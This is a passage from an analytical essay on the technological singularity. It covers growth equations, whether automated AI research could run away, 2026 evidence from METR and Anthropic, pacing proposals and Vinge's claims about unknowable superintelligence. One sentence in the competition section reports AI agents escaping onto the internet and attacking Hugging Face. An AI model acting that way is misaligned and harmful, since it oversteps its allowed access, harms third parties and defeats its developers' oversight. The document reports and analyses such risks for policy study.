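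Even large gains cannot produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. A exceeds anything in physics within a few rounds, but there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 100.6 units of time, at the end of which A is infinite.

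Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of a model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each time computer speed doubles, the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next ones take 1 year, 0.5 years, 0.25 years and so on, and infinitely many doublings finish within 4 years.

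The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes money. He assumed that human computer scientists alone halve the cost of computing every four years, and that adding artificial ones speeds this up in proportion to the size of the whole community. A fixed annual budget buys more artificial scientists as they become cheaper. If a year's budget could at first buy a machine community as large as the human one, his equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.51, so a hundredfold cut in spending made the wait less than five times as long.

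Solomonoff thought the infinity marked the point where his equations broke down, probably because the cost of computing could not keep falling exponentially. Each stage of that fall had required a radically new technology, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" in technologies that nobody had yet discovered. He instead forecast that the scientific community would become at least 100 times larger in the 11 years.

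### Applying the equation to AI research

Most recent models of AI research start from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Economists call it semi-endogenous, because research produces growth within the model but cannot sustain it unless the number of researchers also rises. Ord writes its main equation as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating some of each other's work when more of them work at once. The exponent β is above 0 and allows for ideas becoming harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

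If L is constant, the exponent on A is less than 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of real economies to population growth, which supplied more and more researchers.

AI changes the result because better technology can itself supply researchers. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, C is the amount of computing hardware, and AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then C × A, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this in place of L gives

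dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is constant, this has the form kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. A singularity occurs whenever λ is greater than β, that is, whenever the effect of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

A small increase in β can delay the singularity or prevent it. If λ is 0.6 and efficiency initially grows at 100% a year, a β of 0.4 gives an r of 1.2 and a singularity after 5 years. With a β of 0.5, the singularity comes after 10 years. There is no singularity at 0.6, where growth is exponential, or at 0.7, where it is slower than exponential. Published estimates of the returns to AI research fall on both sides of the threshold.

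Solomonoff doubted that duplicated effort would be such a problem for machines. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that two human scientists can share only what they can put into words, while the parts of one large machine can share all their information. He expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive. That would mean a λ above 1, which Jones's theory rules out, and would make a singularity more likely.

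Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extended this kind of model to several research sectors and let higher economic output pay for more research. In their simple simulation, AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity followed within six years. Modest automation outside software can therefore push the model past the threshold. The six-year figure is less informative about timing, because Ord's objection about the length of a round applies to continuous models like this one.

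Ord also notes that A in these models measures efficiency, so an infinite A would mean unlimited AI labour of the same quality. He treats this as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI could also use its research effort to make itself more intelligent. But nobody has yet modelled that process properly.

### How the choice of measure matters

Researchers have no agreed unit of intelligence, and different scales can give quite different but correct descriptions of the same progress. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale used to rate players. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning against a fixed opponent, so the programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

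Taking a logarithm can therefore turn super-exponential growth into slower growth, but it cannot remove a singularity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) shows why with a model in which each unit added to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by a constant factor, so that V = e^W. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows at rate V. Speed then follows dV/dt = V², the equation in the worked example, and knowledge is the logarithm of speed. When speed is a million, knowledge is only about 14, yet both pass every finite level by the same date.

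A measure with a maximum value behaves differently. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of its tasks correctly at t = 0, and its score rises in a straight line to 100% at t = 1. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 100 at t = 0.9, 1,000 at t = 0.99 and infinite at t = 1. The singularity exists only in the number of tasks per failure, and it means only that the system stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks.

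Ord gives a similar example and compares it with the event horizon of a black hole. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from his choice of coordinates.

This matters for one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the research group METR's estimate of the longest tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take humans. An infinite result would mean only that a system could do tasks of that type of any length without failing. According to Ord, the system might still be unable to learn continually or think creatively, and another system might do harder tasks with far less computing power.

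### Floors and ceilings

A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but this soon stops producing improvements unless the model itself changes. Forethought estimated in 2025 that training a new leading model took about three months and that building a chip factory took years. AI might shorten both, but some minimum would remain.

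Even a very short minimum time for each doubling keeps growth from becoming infinite. In the earlier example, computer speed doubles after 2 years, then after 1 more year, then after another 0.5 years, and so on, becoming infinite after 4 years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the computers are instead 64 times as fast after 4 years as they were at the start. From then on, growth is exponential, with speed doubling every month and increasing 4,096-fold each year.

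Capability may also have a ceiling. Ord lists several possible ones, including the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, information missing from training data, and the energy of a single star. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. The ceiling may still be very far away. Forethought estimated that software improvements alone could raise the effective computing power of AI by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

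Hanson's 1998 collection of comments on Vinge's Singularity includes the argument that growth has a ceiling because "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term does this only if it eventually grows faster than the feedback. For example, the equation dA/dt = A², starting at A = 1, reaches a singularity at t = 1. Subtracting 0.5A from the right-hand side only delays the singularity to about t = 1.39. Subtracting A³/1000 instead, which is tiny at first, makes A level off at 1,000.

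Ord combines the floor on generation time with the ceiling on capability to describe how an intelligence explosion might go. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, capability nears its ceiling and levels off.

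This path assumes that every round improves capability by the same percentage, which may not be true. But it shows how an equation with a singularity could describe one stage well and still be wrong about where the process ends. Ord adds that growth without a singularity can be dangerous too. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

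### What an infinite value means for a forecast

A model that predicts infinite growth at a finite date must stop working by that date. Sandberg argues that such models can still describe growth well for a time, and quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette's view that mathematical singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". But the equation can't be used to predict the new regime, since the same curve could be followed by a plateau, steady exponential growth or a collapse.

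The population equation stopped working long before the date when it predicted an infinite population. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the world's population was still ahead of the predicted curve in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday. After that it fell behind. The formula gives 8 billion people in about 2004, but the world reached that number in 2022. The doubling from 4 billion had taken 48 years, the same as the previous doubling. Shendruk (2026) calculated in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that under the formula, the population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

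The average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in 1960 to 2.2 today. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this. That is a fair criticism of the equation, but the paper did discuss cutting the average family to just over two children and imagined a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster never believed the population would become infinite and expected some such control to develop.

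The curve's long success made it look more reliable than it was. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about ten. Although the estimates had been converging for over a thousand years, the population began to depart from the curve within 35 years of the paper's publication.

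The opposite mistake is also possible, because growth towards a singularity can look like a steady exponential until quite late. Moravec modelled this by assuming that people continue research at a constant pace while computers gradually overtake them. If one unit of time is the period in which human research alone would multiply computer speed by about 2.7, then speed in the model is less than 1% above the exponential trend five units before the singularity. It is 58% above the trend one unit before, and more than ten times the trend a tenth of a unit before.

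None of this supports Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable. Anyone who knew k, r and the starting level could calculate A at every moment before the hyperbola's asymptote. Other methods may still work where the curve fails. The population equation gives no value after 2026, but Hart reports that the best current estimates have the population peaking at 10.3 billion towards the end of this century.

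## Whether AI progress will run away

The growth equations describe AI only if improvements in AI keep helping to produce further improvements. Vinge assumed this in his second premise, where he expected superhuman intelligence to become the driving force of progress and speed it up. Critics have disputed this since the 1990s, and since 2025 researchers have been able to test part of it inside AI companies.

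### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

Good needed only a few sentences to get from one ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers broke the argument into separate steps, so that critics could say exactly which one they rejected. By "AI" he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An "AI++" would be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

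1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers expected AI within centuries and each further step within decades. He made every premise conditional on nothing stopping this progress. A disaster, a lack of interest in building the machines, or a decision to prevent them could stop it.

Step 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can readily improve it and the improved version makes more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust it to produce a child far more intelligent than any before. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers who reached human level by training a neural network could then use more data, a better algorithm or faster chips. Step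 2 now looks like a fairly safe assumption, since developers have been improving AI systems in these ways for years.

Step 3 is harder to defend. Chalmers based it on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent designer is always better at designing intelligent systems, and better by the same proportion. Thorstad (2024) examines this thesis in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, and each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The 25th machine is then almost 11 times as intelligent as the original designers. But if each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than those designers. Chalmers therefore needs gains that don't shrink, or at least don't shrink for a long time.

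Chalmers supported the thesis with one observation about people. He thought Alan Turing's ability to design things was not enormously greater than an average person's, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

### Whether the gains shrink

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects to the growth that Chalmers and Bostrom expect afterwards, which he considers so unusual that only very strong evidence could make it likely. The example of Turing falls well short of that. It is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that proportionality would hold over many rounds. It also concerns skill at design, which is different from intelligence. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent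 than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems.

Both criticisms are fair, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support. Thorstad's argument that the thesis is false rests mainly on the claim that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

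Hanson had made much the same objection to Vinge in 1998. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so engineers who are smarter than their predecessors also face harder tasks.

One reply to Thorstad draws on his own example of computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad regards this as unsustainable, and it probably is for an industry that depends on human researchers. But in an intelligence explosion, progress itself would supply the extra researchers. Thorstad answers that the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research, and that even a slow decline in productivity becomes severe over many rounds of improvement. That is true, but the number of researchers grows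 over the same rounds. The outcome depends on whether their number grows faster than their productivity falls, and nobody can work that out without measurements.

#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A single step that can't be sped up can also limit the speed of a whole process. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a ten-hour computation becomes instantaneous, the rest still takes an hour, so the whole computation is only ten times as fast. Training large models and building chip factories are steps of this kind in AI research. The philosopher Max More raised the problem in Hanson's 1998 discussion, writing that even a very fast mind would still need to run experiments, wait for the results, and get slower minds to cooperate.

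This is a strong objection to the most extreme forecasts. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. A bottleneck that limits research to ten times its old speed would rule out that growth but still allow the tenfold speedup, which is all that Vinge's premise needs.

AI progress also faces physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much power through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad concludes that growth will slow as it meets such limits, and eventually it must. How much that matters depends on how far away the limits are. If software can improve by many orders of magnitude before reaching them, as Forethought has estimated, AI could far surpass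 humans before its progress levels off.

#### More computing for modest gains

Thorstad's most original objection is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by the computer scientist Neil Thompson and colleagues, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear improvements in performance. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, which few people would accept.

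This counts against forecasting intelligence directly from chip performance, as Kurzweil tends to do, but it is a weaker objection to the feedback loop. Chess and Go ratings, for instance, are logarithmic, so they make exponential gains look linear. More importantly, the loop depends on how much research an AI system can do, and a system that scores only slightly higher on some test might be able to take over a whole category of research that earlier systems couldn't do. Thorstad could reasonably ask for evidence that this happens, and there was very little when he wrote.

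#### Bostrom's version

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined the rate at which intelligence rises as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to produce a given gain in intelligence. If optimization power is high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough, an intelligence explosion follows. This argument does not use a proportionality thesis.

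Thorstad accepts the formula but not Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to stay low. Some of them describe plausible but limited gains. For example, the first computer copy of a human brain could probably be quickly simplified to run faster, but Bostrom conceded that such changes would soon bring diminishing returns. Training AI on a larger library would also help, but it wouldn't obviously lead to superintelligence. Thorstad thinks the remaining reasons either restate the hope of an intelligence explosion or misread past trends.

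He shows that Bostrom and Chalmers had not proved their case, but he does not show that progress will not run away. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further, calling the prospect of machines building smarter machines "purely speculative" because nobody can say exactly what operations they would have to carry out (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*). Häggström replies that this argument would apply equally to any technology that nobody has yet invented. It also requires more knowledge than developers usually have, since people have built programs that beat every human at chess without being able to list the moves those programs would make.

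### Estimating the returns to software research

The fastest route to an intelligence explosion would not depend on making more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if AI took over all the research at an AI company while its stock of computer hardware stayed the same, so that progress could come only from better software.

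Eth and Davidson first collected estimates of how quickly software has improved. In most of these, efficiency means how little computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance.

| What became more efficient | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Running image-recognition systems, 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Training image-recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
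| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | about 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Cost of running language models, since late 2021 | about 3.6 months |

One estimate, which gives most weight to language models, is that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, or quadruples each year. This may overestimate the rate of improvement, because the cost of running a model also falls when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. It may also underestimate the rate, because it leaves out most improvements made after a model's main training. Outside AI, progress has been much more uneven. Researchers who surveyed algorithms in general found that nearly half of the families had hardly improved over several decades.

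Eth and Davidson compared the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort to judge whether progress would feed on itself, since the companies were also hiring more researchers. If efficiency doubles every six months while research effort doubles every year, the ratio of the two growth rates is 2. This ratio is λ/β in the notation of the previous section, so a ratio above 1 means that extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. They concluded that the ratio was probably above 1, in which case progress would keep accelerating after full automation and could produce far better systems within months.

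The weakest part of this calculation is that it measures effort by the number of human researchers. Research also requires computing power for experiments, and companies have been adding that quickly too. If much of the past progress came from running more and bigger experiments, the researchers contributed less than the calculation implies, and adding AI researchers without more chips would also achieve less. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power and the months it takes to train each new model would slow progress. They think more efficient software could partly solve both problems by reducing the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

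#### When an improvement needs a bigger computer

Estimates of efficiency gains can also be too high because some inventions work well only in very large models. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Suppose a new design makes small models 1.1 times as efficient, but makes models trained with 100,000 times as much computing power 4 times as efficient. A company that measures the gain after scaling up will credit its researchers with the full factor of 4. During an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, the company could not scale up, so it would gain only the factor of 1.1.

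Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In another of his examples, which covers a whole year, a company's 2026 methods appear about 3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods, but only 2.5 times as efficient if the company tests them with the old amount of computing power. That would lower the estimated growth rate by about a sixth, which would matter only if the ratio were already close to 1. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle this.

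Whether AI progress runs away also depends on where the gains come from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public data sets and published model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. AI could probably automate choosing and filtering data, since a system can try many filters and see which one helps. But the supply of human-written text to filter is limited, and Patel and Han did not test whether AI-generated text can make up the shortfall. They also warn that large models may gain less from careful filtering than the small ones they trained.

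The leading AI companies have begun to disclose how they get their results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. On the same day, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Outsiders' estimates had usually been higher.

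This makes a software explosion more plausible, because progress has been coming from better methods, not just bigger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train its final model cheaply and still need an enormous number of experiments to learn how, which is the bottleneck Eth and Davidson worried about.

### Evidence from inside the companies

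These estimates use data from a time when humans did nearly all the research, but by 2026 AI was doing a good deal of it. In September, more than twenty researchers warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They published their paper through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, and Stan (2026) reports its main figures in *The window for action may close*. AI wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

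GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* tentatively extrapolates that by mid-2028, AI will complete research projects that take people months. According to the paper, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

The share of the work AI does is an unreliable guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The amount of code produced is an even less reliable guide. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that faster coding does not necessarily speed up research by nearly as much, though some of his colleagues disagree. A researcher who spends half the day coding and the other half planning, waiting for experiments and reading results could at most double their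 pace, even if AI did all the coding perfectly and instantly. Some of the extra code may also go into testing ideas that weren't worth testing before.

#### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen by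 only about a fifth without AI's help.

The figure of two is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at messy real-world work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

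Even so, this is much better evidence than the surveys that came before it. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little information about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met roughly when capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read its results as showing that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. She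 adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

AI progress will run away only if the speed-up compounds, with each improved AI raising the pace again. A single doubling of pace followed by steady progress would not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop the pace from rising further. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but METR has measured only one speed-up over about a year, and many different curves would fit that.

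#### An earlier speed-up

AI progress has already sped up once, and AI systems doing research were probably not the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose almost twice as fast over the last two years of the data as over the two years before. Epoch AI dates this change to April 2024. It also found a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024, in METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI can complete. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

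At the start of 2025, AI wrote only a few per cent of the approved code at Anthropic, so it can't have contributed much to a change in early 2024. A new training method seems a better explanation. Such an advance can temporarily double the pace of progress, which would look from outside like the start of an intelligence explosion. METR's attempt to separate AI's contribution from other causes therefore matters more than the overall speed.

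Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so future tests may be harder to carry out.

#### What researchers expect

Researchers disagree about whether AI progress will run away. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at the leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected AI to become very good at coding first and then move on to research. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the people from the companies.

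The sample is too small and self-selected to show what the profession thinks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, choosing some because they had written about self-improving AI and finding others through personal connections and recommendations. The interviews are more useful for showing what people disagree about, which is mostly what happens after AI can do a researcher's job.

New data may not settle this disagreement. In January 2026, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported on an expert workshop it had held the previous July. The experts disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, and they started from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks research consists mainly of writing code and running experiments will see the jump from 1% to 26% as the beginning of an explosion, while someone who thinks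 it depends on a few rare ideas will see a better set of tools. CSET concluded that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

### Why the economy has not followed

There is no sign of runaway growth outside AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. At that rate, output per hour would take about 33 years to double.

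The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks the pattern is old. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he argued that people who spend their lives around computers see very rapid change and fail to notice that progress elsewhere has slowed to a crawl. He could already download shelves full of books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. Americans, he added, were spending more time in their cars than a generation before, and often moving more slowly.

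Quiggin also gives a reason why rapid progress in computing need not speed up everything else, and applies it to AI in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). Suppose the price of computation falls by 99%. If people respond by buying 100 times as much, they spend the same amount as before, and computing keeps its old share of the economy. Economists call this an elasticity of demand of 1. If people bought 1,000 times as much, their spending would rise tenfold, and after a few more price cuts of that size computing would make up most of the economy. If they bought only 10 times as much, its share would shrink.

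Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that the share has stayed roughly constant. He thinks superintelligent agents could push the elasticity well above 1. In late November 2026, he found it a little more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, but said nobody could tell for sure.

His argument helps correct Kurzweil's expectation that progress in computing would speed up medicine, transport and everything else, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI research will run away. A few thousand researchers could work twice or even ten times as fast without visibly changing a country's output. The productivity figure is therefore consistent with no explosion, but also with one that has begun inside a few companies and has not yet affected anyone else. It does show that AI research can speed up for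 a time without faster economic growth, as More's point about slow experiments and slower collaborators suggests.

### Whether competition makes it unavoidable

Chalmers allowed for people deciding to prevent superhuman AI, but Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, it would. He expected competition to push governments to continue even if all of them understood the threat and feared it.

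Some of the evidence from 2026 supports him. Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to stay ahead of competitors by keeping their best AI for their own research. One professor predicted that once human researchers became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to slow down, or "pace", the most advanced AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic wrote that it would expect its figures for AI-led research to change if there were coordination on pacing, meaning that others slowed down too. Meanwhile it has kept building stronger models. Kaplan's December charts include unreleased models from August, September and November, and 凤凰网 reported that the November model was much more capable than anything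 Anthropic had released.

But competition has not entirely stopped companies from holding back. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. On 22 November, however, Pachocki published a chart that included an unreleased OpenAI model from that month, which suggests that the pause was short or did not cover everything.

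Alongside the chart, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI to an agreed standard. Kaplan welcomed the idea and wrote that the industry must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but said the measure has drawbacks. It does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its AI a much better researcher.

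Any such rule has to be hard to evade. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and they focus mostly on defining this work so that a company couldn't escape the limit by relabelling it. The Cambridge paper proposes government oversight instead. 정 (2026) reports in a Korean news article, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, that the researchers asked for companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, for regulators to place permanent inspectors inside them, and for a way to cut back or halt development if a company fails to meet safety standards.

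Vinge's argument shows that one company or country can't prevent superhuman AI by abstaining, but not that all of them together can't. A company that fears superhuman AI, but fears losing to its rivals even more, has a reason to accept a limit that also binds them, provided it can check that they comply. Vinge could still say that any such agreement will eventually break down, and a pause of a few months can't prove him wrong. But that would be a claim about many decades, and it wouldn't support the date of 2030.

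Vinge did not think that avoiding the singularity would make people safe. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he said that a slowdown might give people time to catch up with their own discoveries and rewrite a century of bad software, but that it might also worsen humanity's chances of surviving the century, because the threats of war and environmental damage would remain.

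## Whether humans could predict or understand a greater intelligence

Vinge's third premise, that humans cannot foresee what a superhuman intelligence will do or make, does not depend on runaway AI progress. He never offered a proof of it, and argued for it mainly by comparing people with animals.

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More recalls Vinge's best-known version of the comparison, in which a time machine brings Mark Twain, who died in 1910, forward to 1997. Vinge thought that a day or two would be enough to explain to Twain how the world worked, and that Twain would love it. The same explanation would leave a goldfish "permanently clueless". Past technology had only changed the world in ways that people could come to understand, as Twain could, but Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would leave them as clueless as the goldfish.

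The story is about understanding rather than prediction. Twain could follow an explanation of 1997, but in 1897 he could not have forecast the moon landings or the World Wide Web. If failing to foresee the next century were enough for a singularity, one would already have happened between those years. Vinge used the goldfish to make the stronger claim that people would not understand the world after a singularity even if they could see the results and had a patient teacher.

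### The exchange of 1998

Most people who had argued with Vinge before 1998 doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. But when Hanson invited comments, Vinge noticed that the respondents objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

In his own comment, Hanson criticized the goldfish analogy, which assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that no creature can understand anything about those far above it. Hanson thought that whether a mind was general mattered much more than its distance from another mind on that scale. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and restricted ones, which can't. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems to have no abstract understanding of anything, so its failure is poor evidence about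 what happens when one general mind studies a more capable one.

Hanson added that people already knew a good deal about minds from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals, and that groups of people understand things no single member does. Researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers, for example, within a few years of taking them seriously. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than end at a wall. He also asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to see further.

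Hanson's threshold makes the goldfish a bad comparison, but being able to understand something in principle may not help much in practice. A person with unlimited time and paper could follow any chain of reasoning one step at a time. But nobody will follow a chain of a billion steps, and someone who did might still miss its point. Dividing the work among many people helps when a problem splits into parts that one person can understand. Nobody knows whether all the ideas of a strongly superhuman mind would split that way.

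In the open debate, the programmer Hal Finney asked whether insects' behaviour can work as a prediction about people, even though insects probably understand nothing about them. Butterflies keep away from large animals. People sometimes catch butterflies, so this instinct works as a correct prediction of the human behaviour that matters to butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside people without understanding what people are doing. Finney concluded that humans might draw some simple and correct conclusions about minds whose thoughts they could never follow.

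This is a good argument against the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing, but it isn't very reassuring. Natural selection fitted the butterfly's instincts to the world over many generations by killing the insects whose instincts were wrong, and humans couldn't count on so many attempts. The butterfly's rule also works against a child with a net but gives no warning of a farmer who ploughs up the meadow, and farmers harm butterflies far more than children do.

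#### Vinge's retreat

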